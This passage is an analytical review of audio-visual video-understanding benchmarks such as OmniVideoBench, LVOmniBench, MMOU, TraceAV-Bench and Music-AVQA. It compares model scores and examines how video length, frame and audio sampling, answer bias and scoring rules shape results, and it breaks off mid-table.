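*SleuthVLM* (Wu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which the model, Claude Opus 5.5, never receives the sound. Speech recognition software transcribes the soundtrack, and a second program adds the start and end time of each word. The transcript also marks every gap of at least three seconds without speech, because such gaps often contain music or noises. Claude then searches the transcript and views frames or short silent clips from the relevant moments, taking up to 50 turns per question.

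This system averaged 75.0% on Daily-Omni, WorldSense, OmniVideoBench and LVOmniBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received the audio and answered in a single turn, averaged 72.4%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sound, because the two systems used different models and only one could search the video.

That advantage shrinks when Gemini also has search tools. On OmniVideoBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 65.2% to 70.1% as an agent, slightly above the transcript-based system's 69.9%. On LVOmniBench, Wu and colleagues gave it their own search tools and let it listen to short stretches of audio. It scored 74.4%, compared with 75.5% for Opus 5.5 without sound.

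Wu and colleagues also list results for two models of the same size and generation that each answered in one pass. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which received a transcript, scored 68.9% on Daily-Omni and 51.9% on WorldSense. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which received the audio, scored 71.9% and 54.0%. The model with audio scored only two to three points higher than the one with a transcript, but the scores come from different papers and the setups may have differed.

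A high score on these benchmarks is therefore good evidence that a system can combine words with pictures. To judge how well it handles sound and music, readers need separate scores for each, preferably with the number of questions each score is based on.

### Vocal traits in JointAVBench

Two JointAVBench tasks cover only vocal traits, the benchmark's fourth audio type. In one, the model must determine where a speaker is, given a line they say and their tone of voice. In the other, it must determine the emotion of a speaker identified by their clothes. Chao and colleagues describe the number of questions as balanced across the four types.

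The benchmark was built largely automatically. Qwen2.5-Omni described the voices, noises and music in short films, and Whisper-v3 transcribed the dialogue. A language model then wrote questions from these descriptions and from captions of the pictures. Human annotators checked 3,974 finished questions and kept 2,853.

Twelve of the 15 tasks belong to a single audio type. The table gives the plain average of their scores, in percent. InternVL-2.5, a vision-language model, received no sound.

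| Audio type | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni-30B | InternVL-2.5 (no sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 6 | 63.6 | 58.5 | 43.5 |
| Vocal traits | 2 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Sound events | 2 | 64.9 | 76.1 | 65.5 |
| Music | 2 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 66.3 |

Music is among the easier types here, whereas in OmniVideoBench it is among the harder ones. Chao and colleagues suggest that sounds and music often match something visible, and the last column supports this. InternVL-2.5 did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on sound and music, although it received no audio. LLaVA-Video, which also received no audio, scored highest of all the models on the task about how a film's emotional tone changes, with 76.7%. One sample question for the music tasks asks for the overall atmosphere of a scene, which a model can often judge from the pictures.

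On JointAVBench, adding the soundtrack raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 33 points at finding when the dialogue mentions an object, and by 27 points at putting spoken and visible events in order. It raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on one music task and lowered it by 0.8 on the other. The benchmark's high music scores are therefore weak evidence that models understand music.

Recognising a speaker's emotion was the hardest task for the strongest models. Qwen3-Omni scored highest, at 35.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. LLaVA-Video scored only 10.0% without sound, so the pictures often seem misleading. Qwen2.5-Omni also did slightly better with sound alone (34.2%) than with sound and picture (30.6%).

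Some of the answers marked correct may also be unreliable, because they are based on Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of the voices. The annotators removed answers they judged wrong, but emotions are often open to interpretation. Using this model to produce the answers might also favour Qwen models on the sound and music tasks, where Qwen3-Omni did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Who says what, and when

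AV-SpeakerBench divides speech more finely. In *See, Hear, and Understand*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,212 four-option questions about clips of 5–30 seconds, mostly from films. They chose clips with several people and excluded those with permanent subtitles. One question is how many times all the speakers mention "red line" after a man in a grey shirt wiggles his fingers. The model has to detect the gesture, locate it in time and count later mentions of the phrase.

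The benchmark has 12 tasks with at least 200 questions each. Some ask who is speaking or how many people speak. Others ask what is visible at a moment marked by speech, such as how many people are in view when someone says a certain line. The table gives accuracy in percent for the six tasks that concern the speech itself and for the whole benchmark.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni-30B |
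|---|---|---|---|
| What someone says | 96.5 | 77.1 | 68.2 |
| Duration of speech | 90.7 | 78.8 | 59.3 |
| Pitch | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Rate of speech | 91.4 | 69.9 | 56.0 |
| Loudness | 94.2 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| Counting spoken phrases | 93.4 | 63.9 | 34.7 |
| All 12 tasks | 93.7 | 73.0 | 54.1 |

A transcript with a timestamp for each word would help with only some of the tasks in AV-SpeakerBench. Software could use it to calculate the duration and rate of speech, but not pitch or loudness, and would also need to work out which visible person said each line. The benchmark therefore tests parts of speech understanding that a large set of ordinary dialogue questions may miss.

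Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker on pitch than on words, even though it had answered 98% of the pitch questions correctly in AV-Odyssey's hearing test with isolated tones. Comparing voices in a conversation evidently requires more than telling a high tone from a low one. The model scored a similarly low 62.9% when counting visible things, so its low score for counting phrases is not specific to hearing.

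Adding sound to silent video raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by roughly 10–20 points across the tasks. Qwen3-Omni gained less, and on some tasks it did worse with sound. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Gemini's lead comes mainly from combining sound and video better.

Some questions can still be answered from silent video, because lips and gestures reveal who is talking. Nguyen and colleagues accept this as a real skill and did not try to remove every such question. These visual cues can also mislead a model. In one example without sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook slow gestures for slow speech and chose the wrong person, but it answered correctly with the audio.

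Nguyen and colleagues also examined five of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors from each task. Most came from mishearing the audio or confusing the order of events, such as using what happened before a remark when the question was about what followed. In one clip, two women said "Okay" in quick succession and the model detected only one.

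## Video length and where the evidence lies

AV-SpeakerBench's clips last at most 30 seconds, so the evidence for each question is close together. In a longer video, a model may have to find one remark among hundreds or connect two events many minutes apart. The model also receives a smaller share of the video's frames, and sometimes of its audio.

### What each length lets a test ask

Ten-second clips, like those in AVQA and AVHBench, are usually long enough for only one event, so most questions ask what made a sound or whether the sound matches the picture.

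Daily-Omni, by Zhou, Wang and Wu (2025), has 684 clips of 30 to 60 seconds. Several things can happen in that time, so questions can be about what was visible during a sound or which event came first. WorldSense, by Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), has 1,662 videos that last from 15 seconds to almost 11 minutes. They average 141 seconds, which is long enough for the scene to change between the first and last clues needed to answer a question.

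OmniVideoBench videos last 6.4 minutes on average and have about three speakers, so the model often has to work out who is who. One question asks what a young man will do if Steven does not stop him, and the answer is that he will surprise his girlfriend. To answer correctly, the model has to identify Steven from the dialogue, hear him interrupt the young man, and see a ring box and a serious expression. The dialogue also mentions cookies, so "get some cookie to eat" is a plausible wrong option.

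MMOU's videos range from seven seconds to 121 minutes, but average under ten minutes. Tao and colleagues chose LVOmniBench's 275 videos from more than 3,000 candidates. These average 34 minutes 29 seconds, which makes 158 hours in total, although the paper gives 140. In one example, the model must combine sound and picture to identify a person called Toby before counting something on screen. Where they could, annotators left times out of the questions so that the model would have to search the video for the relevant moment.

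### Three meanings of "long"

Three different quantities can make a question about a long video hard:

- The length of the video determines how much material the model has to search.
- The length of the evidence is the total time that supports the answer.
- The distance between pieces of evidence is the time from the first relevant moment to the last.

Questions about the same video can differ in how much of it they require and how far apart the relevant moments are. In a hypothetical 30-minute cooking video, "What does the cook say when the oil catches fire?" may need ten seconds of evidence. "Does the cook use the amount of salt she announced at the start?" requires the model to connect two short moments that could be 25 minutes apart. "How many times does the phone ring?" requires the whole soundtrack.

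Most comparison tables give only the length of the video. MMOU and a newer benchmark, TraceAV-Bench, also record where the evidence is.

### Evidence positions in MMOU

Goel and colleagues encouraged MMOU's annotators to use evidence from different parts of each video. If an answer appeared in several places, the annotators marked only the first, so the timestamps can understate how much of the video supports the answer.

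The questions vary greatly in how much evidence they need. One asks what a man in a blue shirt does right after a voice on the radio says a certain phrase, and the evidence lasts a few seconds. Another asks for the order of four moments in a sports broadcast. A third asks why eerie music accompanies clips from a film, and the answer depends on the whole story.

In the main test set of 15,000 questions, the videos average 523 seconds, and the evidence is on average 302 seconds in. The positions are spread over the whole timeline, so a model cannot do well by using only the opening. Goel and colleagues place each answer at the midpoint of its interval, so the positions do not measure how long the evidence lasts. An interval from minute four to minute six has the same midpoint as one from the start to minute ten.

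Goel and colleagues show that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni became steadily less accurate as the evidence came later in the video, with a sharp drop near the end of long videos. They attribute this to poor retention of long inputs. Video length may explain part of the decline, because evidence at minute 40 can only come from a video longer than 40 minutes. Expressing the evidence's position as a share of the video's length reduces this problem.

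### Chains of evidence in TraceAV-Bench

*TraceAV-Bench* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds each question around a chain of separate moments, called hops. It has 2,200 questions about 578 videos, most of them from the benchmarks OmniVideoBench, LVBench and Video-MME. The videos last 10 to 140 minutes and average 35.2 minutes.

Questions have 3.68 hops on average, spread over 15.1 minutes, or 43% of the average video. If each hop takes up to a minute, the evidence fills less than four of those 15.1 minutes.

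Language models did most of the construction:

1. Qwen3-VL-32B described the pictures in each minute of video and kept a running list of people, objects and places.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash added what could be heard in the same minute.
3. GPT-5.1 grouped the minutes into events, looked for distant events that shared a person or thing, and wrote a question with four options from each chain.
4. Automatic checks removed faulty questions, including any that Gemini 2 Flash answered correctly from the text alone.
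5. People checked 15% of each batch. They rejected the batch if more than 5% of those questions were wrong or ambiguous.

Most questions were therefore not checked individually by a person, and mistakes in the minute-by-minute descriptions may remain. In 16% of the questions, more than one option is correct, and the model must select all the correct options and no others. This lowers the chance level to about 20%.

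Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average on the 12 general tasks, 68.3%, and Ming-Flash-Omni-2.0 was the best open-source model with 51.7%. Gemini's scores on individual tasks ranged from 96.9% for following speech to 41.2% for counting visible events. It scored 86.3% when asked for the later consequence of an event, 61.8% when asked for the earlier cause, and 51.5% when asked for the minute in which something happened. All of these tasks use long videos, so the kind of question evidently affects scores a great deal.

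Questions with more hops were somewhat harder. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 55.3% on questions with two to four hops and 47.9% on those with five or more. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 63.9% to 60.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 67.5% to 66.7%. However, the Gemini figures do not fit the main results. Weighting the task scores by the number of questions gives overall scores of 64.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is higher than the model's score in either hop group, which would be impossible if the two groups made up the whole benchmark, so the hop figures probably come from a different run or a subset.

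The position of the first hop had a larger effect. Feng and colleagues compared questions whose evidence starts in the first 20% of the video with those whose evidence starts after at least 40%. Every model did better on the early questions, by 6.9 points on average and by 18.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A chain that starts late has less room to spread out, so it should be easier if distance is what matters. Feng and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the opening. But openings also tend to introduce the people and the subject, so the early questions may be easier.

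To check that the hops were needed, the team replaced them with black frames and silence. Across four models, average accuracy on the general tasks fell from 43.8% to 28.9% when one random hop was replaced, and to 22.0% when all of them were. The 22.0% score is close to chance, which suggests that the annotated moments contain nearly all the useful evidence. With one hop missing, the models kept about a third of their margin above chance, so some questions can be answered from an incomplete chain.

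Part of this experiment looks unreliable. The percentages imply that all four models correctly answered exactly 54 of 227 timing questions with one hop removed and 47 with all hops removed. They imply the same two counts for all four models on the 226 visual counting questions. Four different models are very unlikely to match so closely by chance.

### How many frames the model receives

Sampling a fixed number of frames leaves larger gaps in longer videos. If software takes *N* evenly spaced frames from a video of *T* seconds, the gap between frames is *T*/*N* seconds. An event visible for *d* seconds appears in at least one frame with a probability of about *dN*/*T*, capped at 1.

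Sampling 32 frames from a 30-minute video gives one frame every 56 seconds, and sampling 256 gives one every seven seconds. The table applies the formula to five-second events. The last column gives the probability of capturing four such events at unrelated times, which is roughly what a question with four visual hops would need.

| Frames from a 30-minute video | Gap between frames | Catches one 5-second event | Catches all four events |
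|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56 s | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 64 | 28 s | 18% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 14 s | 36% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 7 s | 71% | 26% |
| 768 | 2.3 s | 100% | 100% |

Real questions are usually easier to answer from sampled frames, because many objects stay in view for longer than five seconds. OmniVideoBench also excludes events that last only an instant. Even so, a model given 32 frames will often lack the one it needs, and a wrong answer is then weak evidence about its reasoning.

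*OmniVideoBench* tested this by giving Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B 32, 64, 128 and 256 frames per video. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of frames for both models. The paper also compared videos of different lengths for Qwen3-Omni and found that, as expected, extra frames helped more with longer videos.

Giving a model more frames does not necessarily bring a clear advantage. On LVOmniBench, Tao and colleagues gave each model as many frames as it could accept. Qwen3-Omni received 768, or one every 2.7 seconds of an average video, while MiniCPM-o 4.5 received 64, or one every 32 seconds. They scored almost the same, at 35.8% and 34.8%. VideoLLaMA2-7B received only 16 frames and scored 27.2%, barely above chance. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of frame count.

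### How much of the soundtrack the model receives

Audio can be cut short as well. Whisper, a speech recognition model whose encoder several audio models reuse, processes sound in windows of at most 30 seconds. Qwen2.5-Omni's developers started from a version of Whisper's encoder and modified it for streaming. Software built around such an encoder can process a longer soundtrack one window at a time, or it can keep only the first window.

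*Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (August 2026) compared ways of processing the audio in Music-AVQA's clips, which last about one minute. Processing the whole soundtrack in 30-second windows gave 97.3% accuracy, and using only 30 seconds gave 95.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. In a musical performance the same instruments often play throughout, so half the soundtrack may contain most of the evidence. Compressing up to 60 seconds into the number of tokens normally used for 30 reduced accuracy to 70.5%. When comparing its model with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored 80.9%, the paper used the 30-second version so that both models received the same duration of audio.

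A 30-second audio limit would cut out far more of the audio in longer videos. Thirty seconds is at least half of any Daily-Omni clip, but only 21% of an average WorldSense video, 8% of an average OmniVideoBench video and 1.4% of an average LVOmniBench video. A model with this limit would miss most of the audio in these longer videos, so its score would be almost no evidence of how well it understands long audio.

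Results from *OmniVideoBench* show what such a limit would look like. The table gives percentage accuracy with both sound and picture, and with picture alone.

| Video length | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with sound | Picture only | Gain from sound | Gemini 2.0 Flash, with sound | Picture only | Gain from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 min | 41.6 | 28.3 | 13.3 | 49.4 | 33.7 | 15.7 |
| 1–5 min | 27.4 | 27.1 | 0.3 | 43.2 | 35.9 | 7.3 |
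| 5–10 min | 25.3 | 24.5 | 0.9 | 41.1 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| 10–30 min | 26.7 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 22.5 | 12.4 |

Sound helped Qwen2.5-Omni a great deal on videos of up to a minute but hardly at all on longer ones. It still raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 12.4 points on the longest videos, so the soundtrack was useful there. Truncating the audio after 30 seconds would explain Qwen2.5-Omni's pattern, but so would an inability to use long audio. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking how much audio reaches the encoder. Lin and colleagues state that they did not truncate the audio in their own tests, and readers need this kind of detail to interpret scores on long videos.

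### Is longer harder?

*OmniVideoBench* reports accuracy for four ranges of video length, which contain 166, 343, 229 and 262 questions, judging by the percentages. In the table, the rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from *OmniVideoBench*, and the others come from Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Up to 1 min | 1–5 min | 5–10 min | 10–30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.7 | 68.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
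| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8 | 64.4 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.4 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 55.8 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| OmniReasoning-30B-A3B | 52.4 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 48.8 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking | 46.8 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

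Every model scored lower on the longest videos than on the shortest, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 14.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each score has a margin of error of about five to eight points, so the small drops could be due to chance, but the drops of more than 12 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiMo-V2.5, are probably real. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on videos of one to five minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped far more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models are not always less affected, although the two results come from different teams.

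Training can remove much of the effect. OmniReasoning-30B-A3B, a further-trained version of the Qwen3-Omni model in the last row, scored 5.6 points higher than the original on videos of up to a minute and about 14 points higher in each of the longer ranges. Lin and colleagues sampled two frames per second, up to 512 frames. If both models received the same input, the original model's weakness beyond one minute came largely from how it used the frames and sound, more than from missing material.

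Test settings can also change the pattern. The two papers' scores for Gemini 3 Pro differ by 1.4 points on the shortest videos, 9.8 points on videos of one to five minutes, and 7.3 points on videos over ten minutes. The 512-frame limit probably doesn't explain the largest gap, because at two frames per second it affects only videos longer than four minutes and 16 seconds.

MMOU has longer videos and many more questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a chance level of 10%.

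| | Under 5 min | 5–10 min | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | Over 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 49.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.2 | 47.9 | 44.9 | 38.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 35.4 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 25.6 | 22.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 39.2 | 33.3 | 9.1 |
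| Qwen3-VL-32B (pictures only) | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (text only) | 40.5 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.7 points between the shortest and longest videos, less than people did (5.7). The text-only model, which received no video, lost 4.1 points. Its decline must come from the questions and options, which apparently make the answers harder to guess for longer videos. A drop of about four points is therefore no evidence that a model struggles with length. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 10.3 and 12.8 points, enough to suggest that length contributed to their declines.

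MiniCPM-o 4.5's fall to 9.1% must have a different cause. GPT-4o mini scored 23.2% on the same videos from the text alone, so a working model should beat chance just by reading the options. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also scored 34.8% on LVOmniBench, with 64 frames per video, and 44.8% on TraceAV-Bench's general tasks, although videos in both benchmarks average about 35 minutes. Most likely, long videos exceeded the model's input limit in the MMOU test and it gave unusable answers. OmniVinci and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 also scored just below 10% in the longest range, perhaps for the same reason.

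Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.6% on MMOU's smaller test set of 5,000 questions and 64.2% on the main set, even though the smaller set's videos are longer (755 seconds on average, compared with 523). People did slightly worse on the smaller set. Its correct answers are almost three times as long as those in the main set, which may give models more information to use.

### Comparing benchmarks of different lengths

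Tao and colleagues argue that models do much worse on long videos, citing scores on LVOmniBench that are well below those on Daily-Omni and WorldSense. Results for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus seem to support this. It scores 84.6% on Daily-Omni, 62.8% on WorldSense, 53.8% on OmniVideoBench and 53.2% on LVOmniBench, so its score falls as the average video length of the benchmark increases.

But the same model scored only 55.8% on OmniVideoBench videos of up to a minute, which are about as long as Daily-Omni's. Length cannot explain the 29-point gap between these two scores. Daily-Omni's questions are easier, and many can be answered through shortcuts. Within OmniVideoBench, the model scored just 2.4 points lower on the longest videos than on the shortest.

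Comparing OmniVideoBench with LVOmniBench supports the same point, since LVOmniBench's videos are on average more than five times as long. The table shows the overall accuracy, in percent, that Lin and colleagues report.

| Model | OmniVideoBench (mean 6.4 min) | LVOmniBench (mean 34.5 min) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
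| OmniReasoning-30B-A3B | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 42.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29.3 | 32.0 |

Three of the stronger models scored about the same on both benchmarks, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni lost ten points. Length may still make LVOmniBench harder, because questions that are otherwise easier could offset its effect. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to keep the question and its evidence the same and vary only the amount of surrounding video.

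Tao and colleagues consider duration a poor measure of difficulty. They rated each question's difficulty as low, medium or high, considering the time span of the evidence, the fineness of the relevant details and the complexity of the inference. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.3% on low-difficulty questions, 68.1% on medium and 45.0% on high. This gap is much wider than the gap between short and long videos for most models.

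The team also sorted 153 of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers on LVOmniBench by cause. In about a fifth, the model failed to find the right moment in the video. Misperceived sounds or pictures caused 34% of the errors, and faulty reasoning caused 23.5%. Both kinds of mistake can also occur in a ten-second clip.

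## Multiple-choice and fixed-vocabulary answers

Software can mark multiple-choice and fixed-vocabulary answers without a human or model judge. In a fixed-vocabulary test, the same short answers recur across thousands of questions, so researchers can count how often each one is correct and check whether a model gives it too often. Multiple choice also works for questions about causes or intentions, whose answers would not fit in a short shared list. But the options always include the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

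### Music-AVQA's templates and answer list

Li, Wei and colleagues built the Music-AVQA questions from 33 templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for an instrument or a position. For example, "Is the … in the video always playing?" can be about a violin in one video and a flute in another. Annotators watched at least 30 seconds of a video, chose a template and picked the answer from the list. An answer became final once annotators had selected it twice for the same question.

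The templates fall into nine types. Two cover sound (counting and comparison), two cover the picture (counting and location), and five cover both together (existence, counting, location, comparison and order in time).

The list has 42 answers: 22 instruments, 12 counts (zero to ten, and "more than ten"), six location types, "yes" and "no". The six location types are probably left, middle, right, indoor, outdoor and "simultaneously", since these are the other answers that *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA* (Liu, Dong and Zhang, 2023) mentions.

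Li, Wei and colleagues give the chance level as 1/42, or 2.4%. This is much too low as a baseline, because the wording of a question shows what kind of answer it needs. Of the 7,402 test questions that *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* used, 2,113 belong to three types with only yes/no answers. Guessing at random on those and getting everything else wrong would give 14% accuracy.

The names of Music-AVQA's question types can also be misleading. Two of the three templates for counting sounds are yes/no questions, such as whether a particular instrument can be heard. The same is true of the templates for counting what is visible. A high "counting" score therefore does not necessarily show that a model can count.

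### How frequent answers raise scores

A model can do much better than random guessing if it learns the most common answer to each template. Li, Wei and colleagues' network scored 54.1% when trained on the questions alone, compared with 71.5% for the full network, which also used sound and picture.

Liu and colleagues called a question template biased if one answer made up more than 60% of the answers to a yes/no question, or more than 50% when there were more possible answers. By this rule, 15 of the 33 templates were biased. They then added 1,204 real videos and about 8,100 questions with rarer answers to make MUSIC-AVQA v2.0. The table gives the percentage share of the originally most common answer.

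| Question | Most common answer | Original | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a voiceover? | no | 79.6 | 48.3 |
| Are there sounds of two named instruments? | yes | 78.8 | 61.5 |
| Is there a sound of a named instrument? | yes | 76.0 | 52.5 |
| Which instrument sounds first or last? | simultaneously | 74 | 41 |
| Where is the performance? | indoor | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| Does one instrument play longer than another? | no | 68 | 53.9 |

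One of these templates is still above the team's 60% limit. The most lopsided template asked whether the sound came from the instrument in the video, and about 90% of its answers were "yes". To create "no" answers, the team gave 794 videos the sound of a different instrument. Half of these sounds came from the same instrument family, such as another string instrument, so that the mismatch would not be too obvious. The team also mirrored some videos, which turns a correct "left" into a correct "right".

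Annotators had also disagreed about the meaning of "voiceover". Some took it to mean a human voice over the music, and others any sound from off screen. Liu and colleagues settled on the second meaning and corrected 169 of the 1,278 answers they checked, or 13%. A model that identifies every sound correctly but uses the first definition would lose points on such questions.

Version 2.0 isn't harder for every system, though Liu and colleagues describe it as more challenging. Amuse, a network built for music questions, scored 83.5% on the original test and 85.2% on version 2.0, according to results collected in *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B*. Version 2.0 changed the training questions as well as the test, so systems can learn from more balanced examples.

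### Testing rare answers separately

*Look, Listen, and Answer* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) kept the biased training questions and changed only the test. A model that has learned to rely on frequent answers should then do worse where the correct answer is rare.

They first ran each test question through a paraphrasing tool 25 times. Three annotators voted on the results and accepted 92.4% of them, which expanded the test from 9,129 questions to 211,572. The number of different words rose from 93 to 465. The team then split the questions by how common their answers were. For each question type, they calculated the normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

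normalised entropy = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible answers and *p* is the share of each answer. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. The team kept groups with a value below 0.9. Within each group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

Suppose a group has 80 questions answered "yes" and 20 answered "no". Its normalised entropy is 0.72, so the group is kept. The average is 50 questions per answer and the limit for a rare answer is 60, so "no" is rare and "yes" is frequent. A model that always says "yes" would score 80% on the whole group, but 100% on the frequent part and 0% on the rare part.

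Ma and colleagues tested 13 earlier systems on this benchmark, MUSIC-AVQA-R, and found that they generalised poorly to both frequent and rare answers. Answer rarity can't explain the drop on frequent answers, so the new wording probably caused part of the difficulty.

### Matching free text to the list

A language model writes its answer as text, which software has to match to the list of allowed answers. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* limits the model's output to five tokens, converts it to lower case and removes punctuation, then accepts it only if it is identical to the correct answer.

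Under this rule, "Two." matches "two", but "two violins" and "2" do not. A model that has never seen the list can therefore lose points for a correct answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 56.8% without training on the task and 80.9% after it. Format alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy rose only from 83.1% to 85.1% on questions about sound, but from 52.1% to 84.9% on questions about the picture. Still, some formats are riskier than others, since a model may be more likely to write "on the left" than to add words to "yes".

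A looser scoring rule could accept any response that contains the right word, but it would also accept "not the violin" when the answer is "violin". Researchers need to report which rule they use, because the same responses can get different scores under different rules.

### Recent scores on Music-AVQA

The highest reported scores come from *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (August 2026). Its test covers only 7,402 of the 9,185 questions in the official test split because about a fifth of the benchmark's videos were no longer available. The model trained on 8,000 questions, about a quarter of the official training set.

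Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%, an average of 96.0% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Most of the variation came from comparison questions, where one run scored about 76% and another 100%. The average may be optimistic because the paper's choices about the model were made using the same 7,402 questions, and because the official split puts different questions about the same video in both training and test.

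The model also scored 96.5% on 3,000 questions sampled from the frequent part of MUSIC-AVQA-R and 95.6% on 3,000 from the rare part. Ma and colleagues defined these parts by how common their answers are, although *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* describes them as frequent and rare phrasings. The similar scores are therefore evidence that the model does not depend on common answers.

In another check, the model still scored 53.7% with both the music and the spoken question removed. It correctly answered 80.3% of the audio-visual comparison questions, which need "yes" or "no", and 44.4% of the questions about order, which mostly need an instrument or a position. The paper suggests that frequent answers or visual cues may explain the high scores on comparisons. But without the question, the model has no basis for choosing which of these kinds of answer to give. Some trace of the question or answer may have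 remained in the input, so the 96% average deserves caution until this is resolved.

General-purpose models score lower. *WeMM-Video* (November 2026) lists Music-AVQA scores of 82.1% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, 79.5% for its own largest model with step-by-step reasoning and 76.2% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. On OmniVideoBench, Gemini leads Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash by 63.3% to 43.7%. Music-AVQA covers a narrow subject and has its own conventions for words such as "voiceover", so familiarity with the dataset may matter more there than general ability.

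### Yes/no answers

AVHBench's yes-or-no questions use the smallest useful answer vocabulary. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores only 50%.

Accuracy alone does not reveal a milder bias. The table shows results, in percent, for four invented models on a test where the correct answer is "yes" for 100 questions and "no" for the other 100.

| Invented model | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Accuracy | Share of "yes" responses | F1 |
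|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| Leans towards "yes" | 95 | 35 | 65 | 80 | 73.1 |
| Has no preference | 65 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 65.0 |

The last two models have the same accuracy, but one of them would report a barking dog in most silent clips. The share of "yes" responses shows this, as do separate scores for the two kinds of question. As with SynthDec, F1 is a poor measure because it gives a higher score to the model that answers "yes" more often.

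Another approach is to score questions in pairs. Liu and colleagues' version of Music-AVQA includes videos with the same pictures but different sound, so the same question has opposite answers. If a model earns a point only when it gets both answers right, always answering "yes" scores zero and guessing at random scores 25%.

The AVHBench scores in *WeMM-Video* are plain accuracy over all questions in the three tasks. They therefore don't show whether a model tends to answer "yes", and they give the most weight to the audible task, which has 43% of the questions.

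### Writing wrong options

The wrong options largely determine how hard a multiple-choice question is. *OmniVideoBench* requires its annotators to write wrong options that refer to something in the video and are relevant to the question. All options must also be similar in length, tone and style. If three are long and one is short, or three are casual and one is formal, a model may pick the odd one out without using the video.

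A further rule concerns meaning. Each option is treated as a set of semantic units, or separate pieces of meaning. The distance between options *a* and *b* is the number of units that appear in one but not the other:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = |*S*ₐ △ *S*ᵦ|

The triangle stands for the symmetric difference of the two sets. The rule requires all distractors to be equally far from one another and from the correct option.

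Suppose a clip shows a man playing the violin on a stage. An annotator might write three distractors by changing one detail each time. The table gives the distances between the four options.

| | Man, violin, stage (correct) | Woman, violin, stage | Man, cello, stage | Man, violin, street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, violin, stage (correct) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Woman, violin, stage | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
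| Man, cello, stage | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Man, violin, street | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

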